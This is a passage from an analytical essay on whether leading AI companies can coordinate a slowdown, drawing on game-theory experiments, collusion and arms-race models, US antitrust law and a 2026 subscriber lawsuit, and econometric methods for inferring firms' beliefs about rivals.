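One objection is that students playing for 20 euros are unlike a board deciding the future of a company. The size of the stakes is the less serious difference, because multiplying every payoff by a billion leaves the required belief unchanged. Large stakes matter if some losses are out of proportion to the rest. For example, a firm that might go bankrupt if it held back alone would need more confidence than the students did that others would hold back too.

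The participants' lack of professional experience is a better reason for doubt, but professionals have played laboratory games too. *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals Versus Students* (Fréchette, 2015) reviewed studies in which professionals and students played the same games. Most of these studies would have supported the same conclusions with either group, but none tested decisions about whether to pause an AI project.

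The experiments may also understate how well AI leaders could coordinate, because most of the players were anonymous and could not talk to each other. *One-shot exogenous interventions increase subsequent coordination in Denmark, Spain and Ghana* summarizes earlier research in which coordination improved with communication, repetition, smaller groups, lower risk and visible actions. There are only a few leading AI firms, and their heads know each other and deal with each other repeatedly. But their actions are only partly visible, and the risk of holding back alone is large.

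Boards decide as groups, and whether groups cooperate more than individuals depends on the game. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) reports experiments with 1,101 people in which teams of three coordinated much better with other teams than individuals did with other individuals. But groups competed more than individuals in games with a stronger temptation to exploit the other side, such as the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003), a review of many such experiments. A board could therefore be more willing than a student to show restraint if it sees the AI race as a coordination game, and less willing if it sees a prisoner's dilemma.

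## How firms can come to share expectations without an unlawful agreement

Students in a laboratory have an hour or two to work out what the others will do, while companies in the same market have years. Economists have studied how these companies come to expect the same thing of each other, mostly to explain high prices. A firm that raises its price alone loses customers, much as an AI firm that slows down alone falls behind. The comparison is awkward for the AI firms because antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly limiting competition.

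### What petrol stations learned from each other

Joseph Harrington's *A Theory of Collusion with Partial Mutual Understanding* (2017) examines how much firms must jointly understand for prices to rise. In his model, it is common knowledge that rivals will at least match any price increase, and that prices will return to the competitive level if someone doesn't. The firms share no view about who should raise prices first or how high. Under suitable conditions, prices still rise above the competitive level, but they stay below what firms with full mutual understanding could sustain.

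Firms that raise prices by following a leader stop short of the price that maximizes their joint profit, because the leader loses sales until the others follow. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Competition leads to a price of 4, and their joint profit is highest at 6. Let a round be the time a rival takes to match a price increase, and let δ be the value a firm puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. A firm will raise its price first only while the price is below 12 / (3 − δ).

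An explicit agreement adds much more to what price leadership can achieve when rivals respond slowly. If they respond quickly (δ = 0.9), leadership can raise the price to 5.71, close to the 6 that an agreement could sustain. If they respond slowly (δ = 0.5), leadership can raise it only to 4.80, while an agreement could still sustain 5.88.

*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces how this kind of understanding developed in Perth, Australia, using fifteen years of prices from every petrol station in the city. Stations must file the next day's price with the state government, which publishes it, and must then charge that price for 24 hours. Over about three years, the leading firms, with BP in front, used price leadership and trial price changes to establish a simple pattern across the market. Prices jumped on Thursdays and then fell by two cents a litre a day, and profit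 margins rose.

Some of this applies to AI. A large firm can go first, and a crude rule that everyone can recognize works better than a subtle one. But Perth's stations could see every rival's price every day, and a failed experiment cost them a few days' sales. AI firms can't observe each other's pace of development so directly. They can see when a rival releases a model, but much less of the research behind it, and releases would be an even less reliable guide to that pace if firms took up Musk's suggestion of withholding capabilities while research continues. Signals would also be less frequent, since three years of weekly price jumps provide about 150, and a firm that released four major models a year would need nearly forty years to send as many.

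The pace of AI development is therefore closer to the slow case in the example, where firms that only watch and follow each other achieve much less than firms that agree. An AI firm that slows first may also lose its position permanently, a risk that a petrol station does not face if it charges too much one Thursday.

### How a few hostile rivals can undo restraint

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) models two countries that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Nearly all types of country prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. A small fraction would arm regardless. Under certain conditions, both countries are certain to arm in the only equilibrium, however small that fraction is.

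The argument works with required beliefs too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a firm is a committed racer, and otherwise its required belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 100%. A firm that needs to be more than 95% confident that its rival will hold back can't be, so it races. That raises the chance that a firm races to about 11%. Now firms that need more than 89% confidence race as well, which raises the chance to 18%, and further steps raise it to 26%, 36% and 48%. By the tenth step every firm races, including those that needed only 20% confidence.

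This distrust is harsher than the kind in the trust thresholds of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it spreads to firms that are not committed racers. But it spreads only if there are firms at every level of nervousness. If no firm except the committed racers needed more than 90% confidence that others would hold back, a 5% chance of meeting a committed racer would not deter the rest, and restraint could hold.

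Baliga and Sjöström find that cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, can create such a gap. In the equilibrium they construct, ordinary types send a conciliatory message, and so do the few that will arm whatever happens. The fairly tough types in between send a tougher message because, given how the countries act after each pair of messages, they do better that way. Their separate message removes the middle of the chain. A country that hears a conciliatory message still faces a small risk that its opponent will arm regardless, but the fear no longer spreads. If the types that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls close to zero.

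The talk works because different types say different things. On 12 September all four leaders sent roughly the conciliatory message, so their posts did little to distinguish the fairly tough leaders from the rest. Musk's later remark that research was unlikely to slow was less friendly and probably more informative. An AI firm that admitted it would join only a deal with strict verification might do more for restraint than one that simply agreed.

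### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so it applies only if firms have agreed on something. In Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc illustrates this with petrol stations. An owner who sees a price of $5.50 across the street can lawfully match it, but can't lawfully phone the rival to ask whether it will stick to that price.

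Firms engage in what lawyers call conscious parallelism, which is lawful, when each acts alone, knowing how its rivals are likely to respond. To show that firms agreed, plaintiffs rely on "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. Common plus factors are a motive to conspire, direct contact between the firms, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same.

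Restraint in a coordination game closely fits the last of these, because holding back makes sense only for a firm that expects its rival to do the same. Courts don't treat that as proof of an agreement, since in a market with few sellers almost any price increase also makes sense only if the firm expects its rivals to follow. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in 2015 that only more extreme action against self-interest suggests a prior agreement.

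An agreement also doesn't have to be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding the same restrictions on other cinemas. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that the others were considering the demand. The Supreme Court held that the distributors' knowing the plan called for joint action and going along with it was enough for an unlawful agreement. The visible list of recipients made the demand common knowledge among the distributors, as a loudspeaker did with information for the butchers and bakers in the experiments, and it was also part of the evidence against them.

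If a court does find an agreement, it usually judges it under the "rule of reason", comparing benefits with harms, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward pauses triggered by tests for catastrophic risk, because most of the people at risk are not party to any sale. But a firm's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the prospect of years of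 litigation.

Felstead mainly argues that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause effective, but would also help prove that an agreement exists.

### The subscribers' case

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly than competition would require gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to companies that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), but not to a firm slowing down on its own or to firms asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

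Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press coverage. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, but none came. Altman then said OpenAI need not wait for one, and Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the firms knew the legal risk and went ahead.

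The plaintiffs' case is stronger than its lack of documents suggests. A court may infer an agreement from circumstances, the essay did call for coordinated limits on pace, and direct contact between rivals is a familiar plus factor. The plaintiffs also don't have to show that the danger is invented, and according to Stan they don't allege that it is. If the firms made a per se illegal agreement, sincere belief in the danger would not excuse it.

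### The case for the defence

The companies didn't immediately comment on the suit, but they have a good answer. Their leaders endorsed a direction without setting a speed, date or limit on training. A plaintiff has to identify what the defendants agreed to do, and "we need to pace the frontier" doesn't specify any action. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint must also contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. Judge Amit Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" when he dismissed a publisher's antitrust suit against Google, according to TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. That case concerned a website's dealings with a search engine, so it is only a loose guide to a case about rivals.

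The request for a waiver can also be read as innocent. Most conspirators don't publicly ask the government for permission, and Amodei had proposed that the government mediate. US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, which should cover much of the July statement and parts of the essay. Lehane described the weeks of contact as work on safety. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to discuss that.

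As private plaintiffs, the subscribers must also show an injury to their own business or property, even though a firm can break the Sherman Act merely by agreeing. OpenAI released Astra, and nobody has identified a product that subscribers would have had sooner without the September posts.

The public record contains much better evidence that the firms agreed to talk about safety than that they agreed on a pace. The fewer commitments the leaders made on 12 September, the stronger their defence in this suit, but the less reason each has to expect the others to slow down.

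The disputes reported so far are about who stays in the case. SpaceXAI tried to split off and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the September statements were an agreement.

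### A waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver, but by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). They found little support. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few firms writing the rules under a waiver.

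Other officials thought an exemption unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. The view that no exemption is needed is close to Altman's. But Altman and Amodei may disagree less than they seem to, since Altman was talking about starting safety work and Amodei also wanted the firms to discuss limits on pace.

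In November, most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed agency guidance, such as business review letters. In these letters, the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One panelist warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that weighing safety against competition would invite agencies to weigh many other social goals too. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

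The agencies could do this in new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in 2024 and were working on replacements in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They also have a precedent in a 2014 statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That statement covers information such as attack signatures and defences, as Mondaq points out. Release dates, training investment and the speed of development are much closer to what competitors are forbidden to decide together.

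Agency guidance is also limited because it covers only what the agencies themselves will choose to prosecute. A judge may find it persuasive, but it can't bind subscribers or state attorneys general, so even a perfectly worded letter wouldn't have prevented the September suit. A "waiver" from the agencies alone would leave the firms exposed to claims for triple damages, because only Congress can create a new exemption.

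Guidance could still help restraint indirectly. Firms that can safely share incident reports and dangerous test results may come to agree more closely about the danger. If the shared evidence made the least worried firm more worried, that firm would need less confidence in its rivals before it held back, and no firm would have to promise anything about pace.

### Lawful ways to raise shared belief

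| Method | What a rival learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional public commitment | The terms on which a firm says it would slow down | The same day |
| Embedded evaluators | What outsiders found inside the firm | When they publish |
| White House accord | Who has signed, and later who has hired an auditor | Signing at once, auditors over about three months |
| Government-set standards | What every firm must do, and who has broken the rule if the regulator says so | When the rule takes effect, then at the speed of inspections |

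The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, made a kind of conditional commitment in its essay on self-improving AI when it wrote that it expected Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This directly addresses the higher-order problem, because a rival that believes the statement no longer has to fear that Anthropic will keep racing if the rival holds back. But the statement is only an expectation, and a firm determined to race could publish the same sentence.

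A promise conditional on rivals' conduct can also look like an invitation to collude. In 2010 the FTC settled charges that the truck rental company U-Haul had invited a competitor to collude, partly through remarks on a call with investors. It is safer for a firm to tie the commitment to its own models, for instance by promising not to train a successor until the current model has passed a named test. Mondaq notes that each company may choose to pace its own models. This kind of promise reveals less about how the firm would respond to rivals, but outsiders can check whether the firm keeps it.

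Embedded evaluators could do the checking. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that firms can hire them without coordinating with competitors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

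Someone working inside a laboratory might learn of a large training run the day it starts, but the laboratory's rivals learn of it only when a report is published, and only if the evaluator's remit included pace. The relevant delay is therefore the time to publication, which neither arrangement fixes in advance. A short monthly public notice saying whether the firm had kept to its own published limits would be more useful to rivals than a long report twice a year. It would also reach all of them at once, which matters for common p-belief.

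METR now works inside two competitors, so it has to be careful about what it tells each about the other. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two recent US appeals rulings on pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. European enforcers can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. A public report on past conduct is easier to defend than a private briefing on a rival's plans. Felstead considers a stronger arrangement, in which each laboratory contracts separately with a common auditor that can trigger pauses. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct pact, but still risky if one firm's failed test stops another firm's work.

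The government could avoid most of these difficulties by making the rule itself. Firms that obey a statute are not conspiring, and a rule with penalties changes payoffs as well as beliefs, so it could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. It also links rivals' choices, so a firm needs confidence in one rule rather than in each rival separately. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated research. Testing alone wouldn't set a pace, though it could delay a model that failed. Trump's opposition makes even mandatory testing unlikely soon.

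The firms instead have the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

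The reports go to each company's own board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method, so a rival can't see the results or easily compare them. The six have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and a rival will learn whether the others meet that deadline. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Meeting both dates would show that the firms can keep a small joint promise about oversight, which is a modest reason to trust them with a larger one.

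The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could become the best place for firms to learn what their rivals think of the danger, but the president's signature doesn't make every subject legally safe to discuss there. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity for fixing prices just because government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. If the AI firms used the meetings to settle on a common pace, they could expect to be denied immunity too.

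## From an observed action to a private expectation

Even if firms use every lawful method of reassuring each other, an outsider can't see whether the reassurance has worked. A firm's private expectation is what its decision makers actually believe, and outsiders have to infer it from what executives say and what the firm does. Economists have long studied how to infer beliefs from actions, mostly in markets for products such as electricity and hamburgers.

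### Why executives' statements are weak evidence

When Amodei said at Davos that AI might outdo humans at everything within a year or two, investors, regulators, job applicants and rivals could all hear him. Each audience gives a chief executive a reason to slant a forecast, and the reasons conflict. A short timeline helps to raise money because it makes profits seem closer, and it attracts engineers who want to take part. It may also alarm regulators, so a firm has a reason to name a later date unless it wants rules that would burden smaller competitors, as Sacks suspected. A firm also has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it hopes its rivals will slow down, or to play it down if it is about to sell shares.

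These pressures push in different directions, and nobody outside the firm knows which is strongest, so a listener can't tell how to correct for them. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis may both have said exactly what they believed, but an executive speaking strategically could have given either forecast.

Asking in private doesn't fully solve this. In *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, a review of research on what firms believe about their markets, Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018) note that managers may have reasons to hide their beliefs from a survey. They think this is a small problem for questions about outside events, such as future demand, and a larger one for questions about a firm's own plans or its competitors' behavior, which are the questions that matter for restraint. Most business surveys also ask only whether something will rise, fall or stay the same, so the answers are too vague to compare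 with a required belief of 47.5%.

Laboratory researchers get more honest answers by paying people according to how well their stated probabilities match what later happens. To do this with a firm, a researcher might have to compensate it for the profit it would lose by revealing its beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Jeon knew of no study in which researchers had tried this.

### Why an action has more than one explanation

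A firm's choice depends on what it believes, what it wants and what it can do. Suppose an outsider sees Alder racing and wants to know how likely Alder thought it was that Birch would hold back. If Alder puts the danger from racing at 40%, it must have put that chance below 47.5%. If it puts the danger at 30%, it could have put the chance anywhere up to 77%. If it puts the danger at 20%, it would race even if it were certain that Birch would hold back. Alder may instead have had no choice, for example because a contract obliged it to deliver a new model by a certain date.

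Economists call this an identification problem. Observed choices identify an explanation if they fit that explanation and no other.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would offer. With £12 to divide, the offers are as follows.

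| What the proposer expects | Offer if the proposer wants the most money | Offer if the proposer cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 50% at £0 to 100% at £6 | £3 | £6 |
| The chance rises from 0% at £0 to 100% at £6 | £6 | £6 |
| The chance rises from 0% at £0 to 100% at £12 | £6 | £8 |

Four of the six proposers offer £6, so someone who sees that offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair or is selfish and fears a refusal. An offer of £3 or £8 would show which kind of proposer made it, because only one kind makes each. Racing is like the £6 offer because firms with very different views of the danger and of each other would all race.

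Economists usually get around the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer preferences. Manski considers this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because decision makers have the same trouble learning about the world as economists do. He also quotes the economist Hashem Pesaran, who wrote that the assumption "cannot be maintained outside the tranquility of a long-period steady state", which the AI industry is far from reaching.

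A wrong assumption about beliefs can badly distort conclusions about preferences. In earlier work, Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to college, an economist who assumes they consider it may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns. Similarly, if Alder raced because it expected Birch to race, an observer who assumes Alder knew Birch was ready to stop may conclude that Alder doesn't care about the danger.

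Even when a choice reveals what a firm expects of its rival, it doesn't reveal the reason for that expectation. Reassurance might help if Alder races because it thinks Birch distrusts it, but not if Alder thinks Birch will race regardless.

### A procedure for reading one decision

An outsider can still learn something from a decision by working through five steps.

1. Name the decision and the person or group that made it. A research manager's choice is evidence about what that manager expects, and the board may expect something else.
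2. List the alternatives that were open at the time, leaving out any that became possible only later.
3. Write down what each alternative was worth to the decision maker, depending on what rivals did. Use a range where the value is uncertain.
4. Find the beliefs about rivals under which the chosen alternative was the best one.
5. Ask what else would have led to the same choice.

Suppose Alder's chief executive postpones a large training run by six months instead of starting on time. Postponing counts as restraint and starting on time as racing, with the payoffs from the running example. The observer doesn't know how dangerous the chief executive thinks racing is, but is fairly sure the figure is between 30% and 50%. The required belief that Birch will hold back is 77% if the figure is 30%, and 30% if it is 50%, so the chief executive must have thought Birch at least 30% likely to hold back.

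The fifth step may overturn this conclusion. Alder might have postponed because its chips arrived late or because its current model failed a safety test. In either case, the chief executive could have been certain that Birch would race.

### How much an action should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how well an action distinguishes between two explanations. It is the probability that a firm would take the action if it holds a belief, divided by the probability that it would take the same action if it does not.

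Suppose that before the postponement, an analyst saw a 30% chance that Alder's chief executive expected Birch to hold back. The analyst thinks there was a 60% chance that Alder would postpone if the chief executive expected this, and a 20% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and multiplying the original odds of 30 to 70 by 3 gives 90 to 70. This raises the analyst's probability that the chief executive expected Birch to hold back from 30% to about 56%.

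Now suppose chips were late across the whole industry, and the analyst raises the two probabilities to 90% and 75%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the analyst should end at only 34%. The postponement fits the belief better than before, but it is poor evidence because it would probably have happened without that belief. Most executives' statements have the same weakness, since a leader who expects rivals to race can endorse pacing almost as readily as one who doesn't.

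A costly signal has a high ratio because a firm without the belief would rarely send one. If the probability of such a firm sending it were 5% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 12, and the analyst would put the probability that the firm holds the belief at 84%. Combining several signals takes more care, because one cause, such as the late chips, could explain them all.

### How economists estimate what firms believe about rivals

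With enough data, economists can estimate firms' beliefs without assuming that the beliefs are correct. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, explains the method for two firms that each choose between two actions. In terms of the two bakers, how strongly one baker leans toward closing on Sunday is

Q = u + Bv

Here B is the probability the baker gives to the other shop closing. The baker gains u by closing if the other shop opens, and u + v if it closes too. In the earlier example, u was −£300 and v was £400, so the baker was indifferent when B was 75%. An economist can estimate Q from how often bakers in that position close, but that gives only one equation for the three unknowns B, u and v.

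The solution is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor affects one firm's profits but has no direct effect on the other's. For example, the rival's Sunday wage bill doesn't change what the first baker earns, as long as the rival's choice stays the same. If bakers close more often in towns where the rival pays higher Sunday wages, and the towns are otherwise alike, it must be because they expect the rival to close.

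Suppose an economist has records from thousands of towns.

| Rival's Sunday wages | How often the first baker closes | How often the rival closes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 20% |
| Medium | 36% | 50% |
| High | 52% | 80% |

Assume for simplicity that Q rises in proportion to how often the baker closes. The baker's closing rate rose by 8 points between low and medium wages, and by 24 between low and high wages. Each change in Q equals the change in the baker's belief multiplied by v, so dividing the first change by the second cancels v. The baker's belief therefore rose a third as much in the first comparison as in the second. The rival's actual closing rate rose by 30 points in the first comparison and 60 in the second, which is half as much, so the baker's beliefs can't be correct at all three wage levels.

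This ratio shows how beliefs change, but to find their level the economist needs to know the belief in at least two places. If bakers judge their rivals correctly in low-wage and high-wage towns, their belief that a rival will close rises from 20% to 80% between them. A third of the way up is 40%, so bakers in medium-wage towns underestimate the rival's 50% chance of closing by ten percentage points.

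*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) developed this approach for firms that plan ahead and applied it to the store openings of McDonald's and Burger King in Britain from 1991 to 1995. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe the case in detail. McDonald's took account of how many restaurants Burger King already had in a district, but Burger King hardly responded to McDonald's restaurants, which is strange for a chain competing for the same customers.

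Each chain's existing restaurants served the same purpose as the wage bill, because they affected that chain's cost of opening another restaurant but not its rival's. To estimate the level of each chain's beliefs, the 2012 version of the study assumed that those beliefs were correct in markets near the rival's existing restaurants. The study rejected the hypothesis that Burger King's beliefs were correct everywhere, but did not reject the same hypothesis for McDonald's. Burger King mostly underestimated how likely McDonald's was to open a second restaurant in markets where McDonald's already had one. Correct beliefs would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in 1991 and by almost nothing in 1995.

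An analyst who assumed that Burger King's beliefs were correct would also have greatly underestimated how much competition mattered to the chains, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). Someone who sees Alder racing and concludes that it is indifferent to the danger makes the same mistake.

Finding an exclusion restriction for AI firms would be hard. A chip shortage would affect every firm's own payoffs. Export controls fall mainly on Chinese developers, but they also slow those developers when they race, which directly improves an American firm's chance of winning. A state tax on Birch's training runs alone would come closer to meeting the restriction, if it changed whether Birch raced but not how fast it could race.

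Other economists estimate how many steps ahead managers reason. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a study by Goldfarb and Yang of internet providers choosing modem technology in 1997. In its model, a manager at level zero ignores rivals, a manager at level one assumes all rivals are at level zero, and managers at higher levels assume their rivals are a mixture of the levels below. The average estimated level was 2.67. This figure is uncertain, because the model fitted the choices no better than one in which everybody's beliefs were correct. But the estimate makes it harder to believe that AI executives reason to the fifteenth round.

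### How long firms took to learn about each other

Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed firms' bids in a new British market for frequency response from its first day. Power stations provide this service by adjusting their output at short notice to keep the grid stable. They had been required to provide it at a fixed price, but from November 2005 each could name its own price every month. The grid operator published all the bids.

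| Period | Average price per megawatt-hour | Generating units changing their bid each month | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2005 – Feb 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| Mar 2007 – May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| Jun 2009 – Oct 2011 | Between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | About £0.5 |

Demand and costs were fairly stable until the middle of 2009, so the earlier swings probably came from firms learning about each other and about how the grid operator responded to prices. Some firms experimented and others followed a leader. Drax, the largest seller, raised its bid for two months at the end of 2007, then lowered it when nobody followed.

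The market took three and a half to four years of monthly bidding to settle, slightly longer than Perth's petrol stations needed to establish their weekly price pattern. AI firms can see less of their rivals' behavior than firms in either market could, so they may hold quite different expectations of one another for years.

To study beliefs before the market settled, Doraszelski and colleagues first estimated each firm's costs from the final period, assuming that firms were no longer making systematic mistakes by then. They then asked what beliefs would explain the earlier bids. For the middle period, the best predictions came from learning models in which firms expected rivals to keep behaving as they recently had. These models did noticeably better than one that assumed equilibrium. In the final period, the equilibrium model did about as well as the best learning model. None of the learning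 models could easily explain the bids in the first sixteen months.

If AI firms learn in the same way, each will judge its rivals mainly by what it has recently seen them do. A few months of visible restraint by one firm might then change its rivals' expectations more than its long record of racing would suggest.

### How closely firms' actions follow their beliefs

All these methods assume that firms act on their beliefs. Researchers can check this when they have separate evidence of what managers think. Guiso and Parigi used a survey that asked managers at Italian manufacturers for the probabilities of different levels of future demand, and compared the answers with what the firms invested. Aguirregabiria and Jeon report that uncertainty affected investment most in firms with more market power and with equipment specific to their industry, as theory predicts. This supports the general approach,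 but it is little evidence of how firms respond to their expectations about rivals, because it concerns beliefs about customers.

Malmendier and Tate used chief executives' personal investments to measure their overconfidence. The measure helped explain how much their companies invested and which other companies they bought. What executives do with their own money can therefore be evidence of what they expect, though it is more direct evidence of their optimism about their own firm than of their views on its competitors.

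A third check is possible when researchers know what each option would have earned. Hortaçsu and Puller used data on firms' costs in the Texas electricity market to calculate each firm's most profitable bids. Large firms bid close to that level, but small firms often offered too little power even when selling more would have raised their profits. After interviewing traders, they attributed this to a lack of skill in the small firms' bidding departments. An observer without the cost data might have explained those bids by attributing an elaborate belief to the firms.

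Doraszelski and colleagues made a similar comparison in Britain, using estimated costs. The ten largest firms' bids differed on average by 8 to 24% from the bids that would have been best in hindsight, but this cost the firms only 0.5 to 8.2% of their profit. One firm, RWE, lost about £768,000 over six years, perhaps too little to justify hiring someone to improve its bids. A firm's choice can therefore be far from the best one when the difference in profit is small.

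The British market also shows why it matters who made a decision. A Drax executive told the researchers that people in the industry set these bids without considering the effect on a closely related market, where other employees handled the bids. Someone who treated each firm as a single decision-maker would have looked for a strategy linking bids in the two markets.

Small mistakes widen the range of beliefs that could explain an action. At a danger of 40%, a firm that expects its rival to hold back with probability p loses 4p − 1.9 by racing instead of holding back. If it never made mistakes, it would race only when p was below 47.5%. If it overlooks losses of up to 0.3, about 5% of its payoff near the threshold, it might race at any p up to 55%. AI firms have more at stake in a pause than RWE had in its bids, so they should take more care, but they have had far less practice.

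### Why AI firms permit bounds but not estimates

Aguirregabiria's method starts from how often firms make each choice under given conditions, and his proofs assume an unlimited number of markets. But the leading AI firms compete in one worldwide race and rarely face the same decision twice. OpenAI's pause in training Astra is a single observation, so nobody can tell from it whether OpenAI would pause in nine out of ten such situations or in one out of ten.

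A firm's expectations are harder to infer when it has more rivals. With one rival, an observer has to infer only the probability the firm assigns to that rival's restraint. With three rivals, there are eight combinations of restraint and racing. Their probabilities sum to one, so seven are unknown even if the observer knows every payoff exactly. Analysts also cannot safely assume that the firms' beliefs are correct, because studies have found biased beliefs mostly in new markets and after changes in regulation. AI firms have had no settled period, like the one in the British electricity market, that analysts could use as a starting point.

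A firm's action only narrows its possible expectations to a range. Suppose again that Alder puts the danger at between 30% and 50%, and may overlook losses of up to 0.3. If Alder races, it could think the probability that Birch will hold back is anything up to 87%. If Alder holds back for reasons connected with Birch, it could think that probability is anything from 24% upward. The two ranges overlap from 24% to 87%, so the fact that Alder is racing is far from enough to conclude that it expects Birch to race.

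A second decision with different stakes can narrow the range. Suppose Alder puts the danger at 40% and races, which implies that it sees at most a 47.5% chance of Birch restraining, if it makes no mistakes. An investor then privately promises to add 2 to Alder's payoff if it restrains alone and no disaster follows. This lowers the required belief to 25%, and Alder holds back. If its expectation of Birch hasn't changed, that expectation must be between 25% and 47.5%. The promise has to be private because Birch might respond to a public one, which would give Alder a reason to change its expectation. An observer who learns of the promise years later could still use it to infer what Alder believed at the time.

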